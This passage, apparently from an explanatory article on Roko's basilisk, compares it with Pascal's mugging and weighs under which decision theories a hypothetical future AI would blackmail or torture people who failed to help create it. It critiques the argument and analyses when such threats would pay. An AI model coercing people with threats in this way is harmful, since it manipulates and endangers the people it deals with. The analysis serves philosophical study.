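The infinite reward in Pascal's wager creates problems of its own. Yudkowsky avoided them in 2007 with a puzzle called Pascal's mugging. A stranger says that unless you give him five dollars, he will use magic powers from outside our world to kill an enormous but finite number of people. Even if you think he is almost certainly lying, he can always name a number so large that you should pay, on a simple calculation of expected utility. In Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon keeps raising the reward he promises to bring tomorrow, until Pascal hands over his wallet in return for 1,000 quadrillion happy days.

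The basilisk argument also relies on the size of a harm to make up for its tiny probability. But a mugger at least tells you in person what he wants. His word is very weak evidence, yet it might make you think that paying him is slightly more likely to prevent deaths than to cause them. The basilisk has told you nothing, so you lack even that reason to prefer one demand to its opposite.

Philosophers have proposed several answers to the mugger, and some also work against the basilisk. If there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be for you, S can't grow for ever, and a sufficiently small p makes the threat negligible. You could also become more sceptical of a claim as the threatened harm grows. Robin Hanson suggested a penalty for claims that one person can affect vast numbers of others. This would reduce the weight of Roko's 10<sup>50</sup> lives, but not of a threat to torture you alone.

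None of these answers is generally accepted. But in practice, if you pay muggers, anyone who invents a large enough number can take all your money. Someone who obeys imagined AIs is vulnerable even without a mugger, because she can invent the next demand herself.

### What a defender would have to show

To rescue Roko's argument, a defender would need evidence for each of these claims:

- An AI with this policy is likely enough to exist, and it can harm you or someone you care about.
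- It can tell whether you helped.
- It has a reason to punish people for choices that they have already made.
- People's choices track its policy closely enough to make the punishment worthwhile, or it would punish them whatever they did.
- Rival AIs that would punish you for helping are less likely or less dangerous.

The third claim depends on the AI's decision theory, and your response depends on yours.

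| Decision theory | If the AI follows it | If you follow it and believe in the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | It doesn't punish you, because it can't change the past | You help if the expected harm is greater than the cost |
| Evidential | It doesn't punish you, because it already knows whether you helped | You help if the expected harm is greater than the cost |
| Functional | It might punish you, if people could foresee its policy accurately | You refuse if it makes threats only because people give in, and may help if it would punish you anyway |

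An updateless evidential AI might also punish you, because it would choose its policy before taking into account what you had done.

The AI in the basilisk argument would need a theory like timeless decision theory to have a reason to punish anyone, but its victims would not need to hold such a theory. A 2014 article in Slate was misleading when it claimed that the basilisk threatens only people committed to timeless decision theory. An AI looking for people to blackmail would do better with a causal decision theorist, if it could somehow convince her that it would carry out the threat.
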